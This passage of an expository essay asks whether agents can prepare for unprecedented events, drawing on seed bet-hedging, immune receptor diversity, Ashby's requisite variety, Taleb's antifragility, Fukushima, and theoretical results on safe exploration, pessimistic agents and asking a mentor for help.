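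The formula also shows what a capable agent may not know. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for an outcome that happens half the time is at most 7.5 percentage points, so the agent's behavior reflects a fairly good estimate. For an outcome with a probability of 1 percent, the error can be as large as 1.5 percentage points, so the agent may act as if it never happens. For a one-in-a-million outcome, the bound guarantees an error smaller than the probability only if the agent can handle goals with more than two million steps. Richens and colleagues point out that a capable agent need not have learned about rare transitions at all.

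A "general" agent here is one that can achieve many goals, but only in a single environment with a finite list of states and laws that never change. The agent can observe all of these states, but an event of an unknown kind would not be on the list. Every state must also be reachable from every other, so the environment cannot contain traps. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

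In an earlier theorem, published in 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent that adapts to a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned what causes what. Someone who knows only that a falling barometer and a coming storm go together can use one to predict the other. But if a child turns the needle by hand, only someone who knows that air pressure normally moves it will realize that the reading is not a sign of a storm. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one.

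They also conclude that where nobody can feasibly learn how an environment works, an agent has no guarantee of doing well at long tasks and will have to learn as it goes, no faster than it can interact with the world. The theorems don't specify where an agent's knowledge of its environment comes from, so the agent could have gathered it by acting, or its designers could have supplied it.

### Pretraining as inherited experience

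Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text before it carries out any task. If a token is about three quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 4,000 years to read the training text of talkie, a small model by current standards.

For such a model, the limit that Helgason and colleagues described depends on the inherited record and what the model can infer from it, rather than on what the agent itself has done and seen. A model trained on the whole world's weather had many precedents for the 2024 storm in Dubai, while someone there who relied on local rainfall records had none. Calling an event "unprecedented" also becomes a much stronger claim, because it now means that nothing similar happened anywhere in the record.

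How far an agent can infer beyond what it has observed depends on what it learned from those observations. Einstein's equations applied to a universe that nobody had imagined. FourCastNet, trained without strong cyclones, couldn't extrapolate from Category 2 storms to Category 5 storms, although both obey the same laws of physics. The phrase "rationally predicted in some way" should therefore include predictions from theory. The 2013 concession is then still true, but it puts fewer events beyond prediction than one might think. Nobody can say in general which events those are, because that depends on theories nobody has thought of yet.

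A drawback of inheriting a record is that models trained on the same one may share its gaps. Levine and colleagues observe that nearly all modern language models are closely related, because their developers trained them on the web or on the output of other models that were trained on it. The roulette player who learned at a European table could find out about the 00 pocket by asking the croupier, who had different experience. A user who checks one model's forecast against those of five others may not be consulting any source with different experience.

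## Can an agent prepare for events it cannot predict?

Consulting someone with different experience helps only if that person has the missing information. If nobody has it, an agent may still be able to prepare. For example, a household can keep a fire extinguisher without predicting a fire, though its members bought it because they know what fires are. Every way of preparing requires some knowledge in advance, though some require far less than others, and each uses some of the agent's resources even if nothing happens.

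### A grappling hook for a known hazard

*Anticipatory Thinking* (Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer, 2019) describes a kind of preparation that takes a lot of knowledge. An agent considers many ways its plan could fail, rather than predicting a single outcome, and changes the plan to limit the damage. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid to switch on beacons. After any move, the wind may push it five squares west. If the agent passes over a sandpit, it gets stuck and needs three actions to dig itself out.

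The agent first looks for conditions that its plan relies on heavily. All eight moves in the plan require that it can move, and nothing in the plan restores this ability if the agent loses it. It then searches its model of the world for events that would remove the ability, and finds that wind could do so after any of the first four moves. Finally, it looks for precautions, and finds that a grappling hook would take two actions to buy and pack and would get it out of a pit in one.

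Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer score the precaution by multiplying the share of threats it covers by the share of the savings left after paying for it:

4/4 × (1 − 2/12) ≈ 0.83

The 12 is four gusts times three digging actions. This overstates the savings, because using the hook takes one action, so the agent saves only two per gust. The score also treats every gust as certain to strand the agent. This is deliberate, to separate the value of the precaution from whether the danger occurs, but an agent with limited time also needs to know how likely the danger is. If each gust has a chance w of stranding it, the hook saves 8w actions on average and takes 2 to get, so it is worth getting only if w is above 25 percent.

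The search for threats covers only events that are already in the agent's model. If the model doesn't include wind, the agent will never buy the hook. The first step is more general, since an agent can find out that everything depends on its being able to move even if it can't name anything that might stop it. Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer ran no experiments, so it is unclear how well the method would work in a larger world.

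### Seeds that stay in the ground

Many desert plants live for only one season. If all their seeds sprouted in a year without enough rain, the population would die out. Some of the seeds therefore stay dormant even when conditions for sprouting are good. Biologists call this bet-hedging, which means spreading risk by having individuals do different things.

The ecologist Dan Cohen worked out in 1966 how many seeds should germinate. Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, set out Cohen's model. A year is good with probability p. A seed that germinates in a good year produces Y new seeds, and one that germinates in a bad year produces none. To keep the algebra simple, suppose that dormant seeds always survive. If a fraction q of the seeds germinates, the number of seeds changes by these factors:

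good year: (1 − q) + qY = 1 + q(Y − 1)

bad year: 1 − q

Over many years these factors multiply, so the population's long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms:

G(q) = p ln(1 + q(Y − 1)) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

G is highest where its slope is zero, which is where

p(Y − 1) / (1 + q(Y − 1)) = (1 − p) / (1 − q)

Solving for q gives the best fraction:

q = (pY − 1) / (Y − 1)

If half of all years are good and a plant produces ten seeds in a good year, q is 4/9, or about 44 percent. The population then grows fivefold in a good year and shrinks to five ninths of its size in a bad one. After one good year and one bad year, a thousand seeds become about 2,800. If every seed germinated, the population would grow tenfold in each good year but go extinct in the first bad one. It would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting ten years.

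Hedging slows growth in good years. Full germination produces more seeds on average, but only because the one population in 1,024 that gets ten good years in a row ends up with ten billion times as many seeds as it started with. The other 1,023 populations gain little from this. According to *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, hedging strategies trade some average success for less variation, and researchers have clearly demonstrated this in desert annuals. Law and Xue add that plants tend to germinate a smaller share of their seeds where local conditions vary more.

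The best fraction depends on p and Y. A plant can't calculate it, but lineages with a better fraction leave more descendants, so seeds come to inherit a fraction suited to past conditions. That fraction can become outdated. Suppose the climate dries until only one year in ten is good. A lineage that still germinates 44 percent of its seeds will then shrink by about 31 percent a year, whereas the best fraction in this model would be zero.

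Bet-hedging therefore mainly covers events of a known kind with unpredictable timing. It also covers a few new kinds of event, because a dormant seed survives a plague of locusts as well as it survives a drought, even if locusts have never come before. But dormancy does not protect against a new event that destroys seeds in the soil, such as a fungus that rots them.

The same formula applies to gambling. John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, showed in 1956 what fraction of their money gamblers should stake to make it grow fastest in the long run. If Bob wins with probability p and gets back Y dollars for each dollar he stakes, he should stake (pY − 1)/(Y − 1) of his money. At even odds and a 60 percent chance of winning, that is 20 percent. If Ann can always predict him, p is zero and the formula gives a negative number, so he shouldn't bet.

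Bob can hedge by himself because he can divide his money. A seed can't half germinate, so only the population can hedge, and the seeds that sprout in a drought die. An engineer with a fleet of robots could copy the plants by giving the robots different settings. With a single robot, the engineer would have to divide something else, such as fuel or time.

### When is it better to sense than to hedge?

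If a plant could forecast the weather perfectly, all its seeds would germinate in good years and none in bad ones. With the same numbers, its population would grow by a factor of about 3.2 a year on average, compared with 1.7 for the best hedge. Law and Xue explain that a partly reliable cue closes part of this gap, and that how much it closes depends on how much the cue reduces uncertainty about the coming year.

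Detecting cues takes resources, however. In 2005, the biophysicists Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler compared two kinds of microbe in a changing environment. One has a sensor and changes form when the environment does. The other has no sensor, and its cells switch form at random, so a few are always ready for each environment. Every cell of the first kind uses resources to maintain its sensor, while some cells of the second kind are always in the wrong form and grow slowly.

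Take the simple case of an environment that alternates between two states, each lasting τ hours on average, with cells that respond instantly to their sensors. Let Δ be the difference in growth rate between the right form and the wrong one. Kussell and Leibler's result then says that a sensor is worthwhile if it lowers the growth rate by less than

(1 + ln(Δτ/2)) / τ

With Δ = 1 per hour and changes every 100 hours, sensing is better than hedging as long as the sensor lowers a cell's growth rate by less than about 0.05 per hour. With changes every 1,000 hours, the limit is only about 0.007. A sensor slows growth all the time but helps only when the environment changes, so hedging is better where changes are rare. Sensing becomes more valuable when many environments could come next and it is hard to guess which one will, because a hedging population then needs some cells ready for each of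 them.

The best rate of random switching matches the rate at which the environment changes. If the environment changes every 100 hours, each cell should switch about once in 100 hours. As with the seeds, evolution has to set this rate. Law and Xue also found that organisms can get some information about timing without a sensor. In their simulations, where bad spells lasted about five years, a seed's age helped predict the coming year, because seeds that had sprouted at the wrong point in a bad spell left no descendants. Populations grew faster when germination depended on age, but only if good and bad years followed a pattern.

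Kussell and Leibler's model has a fixed list of environments and one suitable form for each. If an environment outside the list occurs, neither sensing nor random switching can produce a cell suited to it.

### Antibodies to chemicals that had never existed

Animals with backbones have a defense that works against many things not listed in advance. Their blood contains antibodies, proteins that stick to particular foreign molecules and help the body remove them. Immunologists call a molecule that provokes this response an antigen.

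The pathologist Karl Landsteiner began testing the range of the response during the First World War. *Karl Landsteiner*, a memoir by a colleague (Heidelberger, 1969), describes how he attached small chemicals to a protein and injected the result into rabbits. If the rabbits had made antibodies, their serum would form a visible solid when he mixed it with the injected substance. The antibodies might have been binding only to the protein, so he attached the same chemical to an unrelated protein and tested again. Serum from some of the rabbits still reacted. A large excess of the loose chemical blocked the reaction, which confirmed that the antibodies were binding to the chemical. They could even distinguish molecules that differed only in where a group of atoms sat on a ring.

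Jerne (1984), in *The Generative Grammar of the Immune System*, stresses that animals can make antibodies to chemicals that didn't exist until they were synthesized in a laboratory. Neither the animals nor their ancestors could have met these chemicals before. Antibodies are therefore a stronger example of preparing for the unpredictable than the motmots' fear of coral snakes or bacterial anticipation, which both depend on dangers that ancestors had met.

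The body makes antibodies before it meets the antigens they fit, though Landsteiner's results at first seemed to rule this out. In 1897, the German physician Paul Ehrlich had suggested that cells carry ready-made molecules that fit toxins. But it seemed absurd for a rabbit to keep a stock of molecules for chemicals nobody had invented yet, so many scientists concluded that the antigen must somehow act as a mold for the antibody. Immunologists returned to the idea that the antibodies come first in the 1950s.

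The body manages this by making its receptors largely at random. White blood cells called B cells and T cells each carry many copies of one receptor, and B cells can release theirs as antibodies. A developing cell builds the gene for its receptor by joining segments of DNA from several sets, randomly removing and adding DNA letters at the joints. Sodi, Cowley and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire* that this process could produce up to 7.7 × 10⁴⁶ different DNA sequences for human T cell receptors. A person has only about 10¹¹ T cells that have never met their target, and these carry at least 100 million different receptors.

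This is a tiny sample of what is possible, but it is enough because the fit need not be perfect. Suppose that one random receptor in a million fits a new antigen well enough to respond. With N receptors, the chance that none of them fits is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ ≈ e^(−N/1,000,000)

A body with one million receptors misses 37 percent of new antigens, while one with ten million misses about one in 22,000. This protection does not require predicting the antigen. When a receptor fits, its cell multiplies. If it is a B cell, its descendants also mutate, which can produce antibodies that fit better.

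The immune system is thus prepared for particular molecules that it could not anticipate. If "prepare for" in the 2013 concession includes this sort of readiness, the concession is wrong about preparation. A defender could correctly answer that "foreign molecule" is a known kind of event for the immune system. But "a molecule that fits this receptor and isn't part of the body" is specific enough to act on, whereas "something goes badly wrong" was useless because an agent couldn't work out from it what to do. The same response of binding, multiplying and attacking works against a huge range of targets, though not against every kind of danger, such as a falling roof.

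### What the immune system pays and where it fails

An animal uses a lot of resources to maintain its stock of antibodies, most of which will never meet a target. Jerne estimates that the cells involved make up slightly more than 1 percent of an animal's weight, and that a person has at least a thousand times as many kinds of antibody as of all other proteins combined.

Some random receptors also fit the body's own molecules, so the body needs information about what belongs to it. According to the standard account, it kills cells with such receptors while they develop, which could leave gaps in its defenses against germs that resemble the body. Sodi and colleagues find surprisingly little direct evidence of such gaps, and think that other cells often restrain the dangerous cells instead. Autoimmune diseases show that these safeguards sometimes fail.

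The most serious limit is speed, because only a few cells carry any given receptor and they need time to multiply. The textbook chapter *Principles of innate and adaptive immunity* gives a delay of 4 to 7 days for the first response. *The Robustness of Cellular Immunity Determines the Fate of SARS-CoV-2 Infection* gives 7 to 10 days for T cells in many first-time virus infections. A germ that doubled unchecked every eight hours would multiply two-million-fold in a week.

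Meanwhile, the body relies on its innate defenses, which recognize molecular patterns that many germs share. This ability is inherited, and it gives the random receptors time to work. The body also keeps memory cells after an infection. *Optimal evolutionary decision-making to store immune memory* estimates that these cells have a head start of 1.5 to 5 days over cells responding for the first time. Vaccination provides the same head start without the disease, but someone must know which germ to vaccinate against.

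The body could also use what it knows about common germs to decide which receptors to stock. Mayer, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2014), in *How a well-adapted immune system is organized*, calculated the best mix of receptors, given an estimate of how often each germ will attack. Suppose that harm grows as m^α, where m is the number of encounters between germ and receptors before one of them recognizes it. If each receptor fits a single germ, its best share of the stock is proportional to

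(frequency of the germ)^(1/(1 + α))

If one germ is 100 times as common as another and α is 1, the common germ should get 10 times as many receptors. If harm rises more steeply, with α = 3, it should get only about 3 times as many. The more steeply harm rises with delay, the more evenly the body should spread its receptors. But if harm levels off after a while, the best mix contains no receptors for the rarest germs, because a few receptors would find them too late to reduce the harm much.

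Mayer and colleagues assume that the body has an estimate of these frequencies and that the frequencies stay constant, so the calculation doesn't cover germs nobody has encountered. But it suggests that an agent with a poor estimate should spread its preparations widely if damage accelerates quickly.

### Enough responses for the disturbances

Ashby distinguished regulators that respond to causes from regulators that respond to errors. He also gave a general reason for keeping a large stock of responses, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Suppose a room should stay at 20 °C. The weather may cool it by 5 degrees, warm it by 5 degrees, or have no effect, and the controller can add 5 degrees, remove 5 degrees, or do nothing.

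| Weather | Heater on | Both off | Cooler on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 °C | 15 °C | 10 °C |
| Mild | 25 °C | 20 °C | 15 °C |
| Hot | 30 °C | 25 °C | 20 °C |

With all three responses, the controller can reach 20 °C in any weather. If the cooler breaks, hot weather produces at least 25 °C, and no cleverness can prevent that. With no working equipment, the room takes on three different temperatures. In general, if each response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, then

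number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

A controller with 10 responses to 100 disturbances therefore cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below 10. Only a larger variety of responses can lower that minimum.

Having as many responses as the law requires doesn't guarantee success. The controller must also pick the right one, so it needs to know either the weather or how far the temperature has drifted. And the responses have to suit the problem. Adding more settings to a heater, for example, doesn't help if the room fills with smoke.

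An agent can also reduce the number of disturbances that reach it. Ashby contrasted a fencer, who has to read each attack and answer it with the right movement, with a tortoise, whose shell makes many kinds of blows and bites almost harmless. The tortoise doesn't have to identify the attacker or choose a response. But it has to carry the shell everywhere, and the shell protects it only from attacks that have to get through it.

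### Keeping options open

An agent that doesn't know which response it will need could try to keep as many as possible available. Researchers have turned this idea into goals that a machine can pursue without any particular task. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these goals.

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future states. If the agent always knows what its actions will do, its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states it can reach. A robot on an open floor that can stay put or step in four directions can reach five states in one move, so its empowerment is log₂5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach three states, which gives about 1.6 bits. In a pit with no way out, it has 0 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment tends to avoid corners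 and pits even though nobody has told it they are bad.

Path entropy measures the variety of whole sequences of actions and states. The agent tries to maximize the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [H(action) + α H(next state)]

summed over all future steps t. Each H is an entropy, a measure of how varied or unpredictable something is. The discount γ, which is below 1, gives less weight to the distant future, and α sets how much the agent values variety in what happens to it compared with variety in what it does. Suppose α is 0, γ is 0.9, and the agent can always choose freely among four actions. The sum is then ln 4/(1 − 0.9), or about 13.9. If it falls into a pit where only one action is possible, everything after the fall adds zero. The agent will therefore accept a narrow corridor now, or a detour to recharge, if this leads to more freedom later.

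Moreno-Bote and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated four-legged "ant". When the ant gets a reward for moving right, it learns to run right and does little else. When it maximizes path entropy, it walks, jumps, turns and spins. It also has a reason to stay on its feet, because the run ends when its body touches the ground. An ant with many practiced movements might cope better if its surroundings changed, but the comparison shows only that maximizing path entropy makes the ant's behavior more varied.

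The review also describes how such goals can fail. An agent that maximizes path entropy could spend forever at a giant roulette table, because every possible bet opens another path, and it would value a thousand slightly different bets above one emergency exit. Empowerment avoids this problem because it favors outcomes that the agent controls, and no bet controls the wheel. But an agent that keeps its options open also passes up useful actions that would close some of them. For example, a robot that never lets its battery run down may never finish a long job.

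These goals count options using the agent's own model. If the model doesn't include pits, the tile above a pit counts as one more place to go, and the robot will walk onto it. Agents that are pessimistic about unfamiliar actions would hesitate there, though pessimism has its own drawbacks.

Having several options can still help in an event that nobody foresaw, as it helped the drivers in Japan who turned around in front of the tsunami. If an unknown event has a 50 percent chance of blocking each exit from a building, independently of the others, a person with one exit is trapped half the time and a person with five exits about 3 percent of the time. But if all five exits are in the basement, a single flood can block them all. Extra options are most useful when one event is unlikely to eliminate them all, and judging that takes some idea of what might happen.

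### Anticipation or resilience?

Governments face the same choice. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished between two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them. Resilience means being able to cope with dangers after they appear, and learning from them. Wildavsky thought anticipation made sense for dangers that are likely and well understood. For the rest, he argued, a society should rely mainly on resilience, because most predicted dangers never materialize and money spent on preventing them can't be spent on the ones that do.

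Suppose a town lists 20 possible disasters, all equally likely and equally damaging. It can afford either to prevent four of them or to build a general reserve of money, trucks and trained staff that would reduce the damage from any of the 20 by 40 percent. Prevention would remove 20 percent of the expected damage, half as much as the reserve. The reserve may also help with a disaster that isn't on the list. But if forecasters could pick out four disasters that account for 60 percent of the expected damage, prevention would be better. So Wildavsky's advice depends on how good the forecasts are, which the town has to judge from experience.

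Wildavsky also argued that richer societies are usually safer because they can pay for whatever turns out to be necessary. Money is useful in many kinds of surprise because its owner can decide what to buy afterward, but it only helps if shops are functioning and there is enough time for delivery.

In *The Black Swan*, Taleb defines a black swan as an unexpected event that has an enormous effect and looks explainable afterward. He thinks people should stop trying to predict such events and instead arrange their affairs so that bad ones can't ruin them and good ones can help them. For example, he suggests that investors put 85 to 90 percent of their money into the safest assets available and the rest into very speculative bets. They may gain a lot from the bets, and if they all fail, they lose only 10 to 15 percent of their money.

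In *Antifragile* (2012), Taleb adds that it is much easier to tell whether something is fragile than to predict the event that will break it. His test is whether harm accelerates as the shock gets bigger. A hospital with 100 beds and a steady 90 patients turns nobody away. If the number needing beds instead alternates between 70 and 110, the average is still 90, but the hospital turns away 10 people half the time. Its managers can find this weakness without knowing whether the extra patients will come from an epidemic, a train crash or something nobody has thought of. Taleb calls a thing antifragile if variation helps it on average, as it helps an investor whose speculative bets have a small, fixed downside and no upper limit on gains.

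The test seems useful and is probably the best general advice here for someone who can't list the dangers. It is easier to use for finding where a system is weak than for deciding how much protection to add.

### Who decides how big the reserve should be?

The hospital could add 20 beds, which would be enough for the swing to 110 but not for a swing to 150. A thousand extra beds would cover almost anything, but they would stand empty for decades and use up money that could have saved lives elsewhere. To choose a number, the managers need to forecast roughly how large the swings can get. By estimating the missing mass, they could learn roughly how likely something new is to happen, but not how many beds it would take.

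Taleb's investor has a similar problem, because losses are capped at 15 percent only if the other 85 percent keeps its value. Governments have defaulted on their bonds, and inflation has wiped out savings. Choosing assets for that 85 percent is a prediction too, even if the investor never writes down a probability.

Taleb's defenders can reply that these forecasts are much less demanding. Judging that a hospital might need 50 percent more beds is easier than predicting which disease will fill them. The immune system also relies on a crude assumption, that threats will have shapes its receptors can bind. This reply is reasonable, but a crude forecast can still be wrong enough to leave the reserve too small or in the wrong place.

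The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 emergency diesel generators, which could replace outside power whatever had interrupted it. When an earthquake cut off the outside supply on March 11, 2011, the available generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 meters high flooded the site and cut off the power from all but one of them. The designers had expected much smaller tsunamis, so they had put most of the generators in basements and relied on seawater pumps to cool many of them. The remaining generator was air-cooled and on higher ground, and it helped the operators keep two of the six reactors cool.

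## What if the first surprise is irreversible?

Engineers at other plants could study what went wrong at Fukushima and move their own generators uphill, because the tsunami hadn't hit them. An agent that learns only from its own experience can't learn from others' failures this way. AERA builds new predictors after a surprise, which helps only if the system still works. If an agent can't recover from an event, it has to avoid it the first time.

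### Two identical doors

Suppose a robot must choose between two doors. One leads to a room where it will earn a reward of 1 every day forever. The other leads to a pit where it will earn nothing. The pit is a trap, meaning a state from which an agent can never recover. The robot has seen nothing that distinguishes the doors. For any rule it uses to choose, there is an arrangement of room and pit in which it falls into the pit with probability at least 1/2.

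Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, and conclude that no learner can guarantee good results in an unknown world without some further assumption. Neither better reasoning nor more time looking at the doors would help the robot. An owner with many robots could send one through and watch, as a desert plant risks only some of its seeds, but a single robot can find out only by going through a door itself.

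Most theories of learning by trial and error leave out traps. Researchers usually assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, that someone returns it to the start after each attempt, or that no single mistake does more than a fixed amount of harm. An agent can then try everything and recover from its mistakes later. Plaut and colleagues object that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterward. Other theorists allow traps but judge an agent only by how well it does from its current situation, so a robot trapped in a pit counts as doing perfectly because no agent could do better from there.

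### An agent that must try everything

Meeting even this lenient standard can be fatal to an agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that meet it, which are called "asymptotically optimal". In every environment a computer could simulate, such an agent's expected future reward is certain to get ever closer to the best it could still achieve from its current position.

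Suppose the agent has pressed a red button ten times and received no reward. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh press. An agent that never pressed the button again would do badly in that environment, so an agent with the guarantee has to press it again. After the eleventh press, the same reasoning applies to an environment that gives that reward after the twelfth. The agent therefore has to try every course of action over and over, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring.

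Some of those courses of action may be fatal. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 1 in 23,000, and with unlimited attempts it falls to zero. The agent escapes only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues count this as incapacity, because an advanced agent with no means of harming itself has lost much of its ability to act. They point out that even a pen gives a person such a means. They proved that, with probability 1, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

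The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the agent can't rule out any computable environment beforehand, which is why it has to take the eleventh press seriously. The second is that its real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. This assumption matters less, because even if there is a heaven, the result holds for every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time.

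A sensible agent would give up the guarantee. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with a mixture of all computable environments, may also stop exploring. In a simplified example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with an even chance initially that this step never comes. Trying the second action is worthwhile at the start. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, and the agent is better off never trying it again. It may miss a large reward, but an agent has to accept such losses to be safe.

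### An agent that assumes the worst

An agent could also treat anything new as dangerous until it has good reason not to. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent of this kind. It has a mentor, which may be a person or a program known to be safe, and it chooses each action in four steps:

1. It ranks its models of the world by how probable they are, given its record and its prior.
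2. It keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds a fixed level β, such as 0.95.
3. It scores each plan by the expected reward in whichever of these models is worst for that plan, and picks the plan with the best score.
4. It estimates how well the mentor would do, using a model of the world and a model of the mentor that it draws at random according to their probabilities. If this estimate beats its own score by a random margin, or if its own score is zero, it lets the mentor act.

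Suppose a robot can cross a river by a long bridge or by a shortcut over the ice. Its most probable model, at 90 percent, gives the bridge a value of 0.6 and the ice 0.9. A second model, at 7 percent, gives the bridge 0.5 and the ice 0, because the ice breaks. An agent that averaged over its models would take the ice, which is worth at least 0.81 on average. With β at 0.95, the pessimist keeps both models, scores the bridge at 0.5 and the ice at 0, and takes the bridge. With β at 0.99, it might also keep a model in which the bridge collapses. Both plans would then score 0, and it would ask the mentor.

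Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a coin and one of them gives twice as much reward, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

The other guarantee concerns any event E that has never happened before. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, by an action of its own choosing, is at most

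(1 − β) / w(E)

Here w(E) is the prior probability of a model that matches the real world exactly until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, this model fits the agent's record as well as the truth does. If β is high enough, the model therefore stays in the set, any plan that causes E scores zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

This model works like Goodman's "grue", since it fits every observation so far and differs only in what it predicts next. The previous proof used the same kind of model for the red button, but with paradise in place of disaster. Both agents have to take seriously a hypothesis that their experience can't refute, but the asymptotically optimal agent tests it while the pessimist avoids doing so.

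Designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it. Some program only has to be able to recognize it within a set limit on time and memory, and the agent's models have to include all the worlds that programs can simulate within a related limit. If the mentor can be trusted never to cause a certain disaster, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause it either.

This caution has serious drawbacks. If describing the real world takes 100 bits and describing E takes another 20, w(E) is about 2⁻¹²⁰. To keep the risk below 1 percent, 1 − β must then be less than 10⁻³⁸, and the agent has to plan for an enormous number of unlikely worlds. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for a while first, which would raise the probability of the true model. If that probability rose to one half, 1 − β could be about 5 × 10⁻⁹. But the calculations are still far beyond any computer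 except in very simple cases. The true world also has to be among the agent's models, and there is no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor. The agent is also just as reluctant to cause good unprecedented events as bad ones.

The 2013 concession is therefore too strong if it means that no agent can avoid an event that its experience gives it no reason to expect. The pessimist does represent E somewhere among its vast number of models, which an agent that starts from a small seed would lack. But the pessimist considers E very unlikely, and nothing in its record points to E, so it avoids E without anticipating it.

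The guarantee covers only events the agent causes. If a meteorite is about to hit the robot on the riverbank, staying away from the ice won't help. The robot might not even be safe on a bridge it has crossed many times, if the bridge has been rusting and the next crossing looks like all the others.

### How often would an agent have to ask?

Asking for help whenever a situation looks unfamiliar is more practical, but it can't work in general. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in the worst case, an agent that asks on an ever smaller share of occasions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would.

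Suppose an agent will face a million situations, spread evenly over 10,000 sections of a line. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Advice about one section gives no information about any other. If the agent asks for advice 1,000 times, it covers at most a tenth of the sections, and in the rest it will guess wrong about half the time. No single mistake is very dangerous, but the agent's chance of getting through all million situations is about 1 in 77,000.

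The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's choices follow a pattern that the agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes. The agent must know beforehand which patterns to consider. Advice for one situation must also be nearly as good in a similar one, a condition Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If a doctor's advice is right for a patient with a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably right for one with a 3.1 mm spot. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the measure of similarity must treat the two spots as very different.

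The agent keeps a list of situations in which it has received the mentor's advice. Before taking an action, it checks whether the mentor recommended that action in a similar enough situation. If so, it acts, and otherwise it asks. It also sometimes asks at random to improve its model of the mentor. In the 2024 paper, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks both go to zero as the planned number of steps grows.

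The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn rewards in a world with traps. Plaut and colleagues describe it as possibly the first proof that an agent can do well and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and dangerous world without resets. Over T steps, the share on which the agent asks for help shrinks roughly in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The bound on its average loss of reward shrinks at about the same rate. Leaving out constant factors, an agent with one dimension asks on about 3 percent of a million steps. With 10 dimensions it asks on 53 percent, and with 100 dimensions on 93 percent. To bring the share down to 1 percent would take 100 million steps with one dimension and 10⁴⁴ with ten.

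A camera image has far more than 100 dimensions, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for a robot that works from raw images. A more compact description of the robot's situation would help, and Plaut and colleagues think that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions. They also acknowledge that their agent measures similarity perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, something nobody has built.

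The mentor has to know what to do in the current situation, but doesn't have to explain why or know the best possible action. The agent's safety is measured against the mentor's, so it will follow a careless mentor into an irreversible mistake. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use such an agent in applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

A mentor can avoid a danger without understanding it. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may never wander into some complicated disasters, even though they wouldn't recognize the steps that lead there. They therefore think it risky to rely on a mentor who intervenes only when something looks wrong. An agent that copies the mentor's actions can benefit from habits whose purpose nobody knows. Either way, the agent relies on inherited experience, which helps at the two doors only if the mentor knows which door is safe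 or happens to use it out of habit.

### Doing nothing instead

Mentors aren't always available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that can only act or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. The agent knows that its usual behavior earns a positive reward in the most familiar situation, and that this reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from there.

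The agent can use this to limit its losses. If L is 2 and it acts only within 3 units of the familiar situation, it can lose at most 6 on any single action. It can explore inside that region, stop acting wherever the results are bad, and abstain outside the region. Liaw and Plaut proved that its average loss, compared with perfect choices, goes to zero as the number of steps grows, if its situations keep coming from the same source. As with asking for help, learning becomes very slow when situations have many dimensions.

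An agent that always acts on the first occasion, whatever the situation, can do infinitely badly on average. This happens if very unfamiliar situations are so common that the average distance from familiar ones is infinite, as in the power laws that worry Taleb. Many standard methods begin this way, by trying every action once.

Caution can't help an agent for which every situation is far from familiar. Acting might earn a reward of 1 every time or be ruinous, and the agent can't learn which by abstaining. This is the two-door problem with the extra option of staying outside. That option is safe only if the agent comes to no harm while it waits. A pilot can't stop an airplane in midair to think, and people who stayed where they were on the Japanese coast in 2011 were not safe from the tsunami.

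### What survivors leave out

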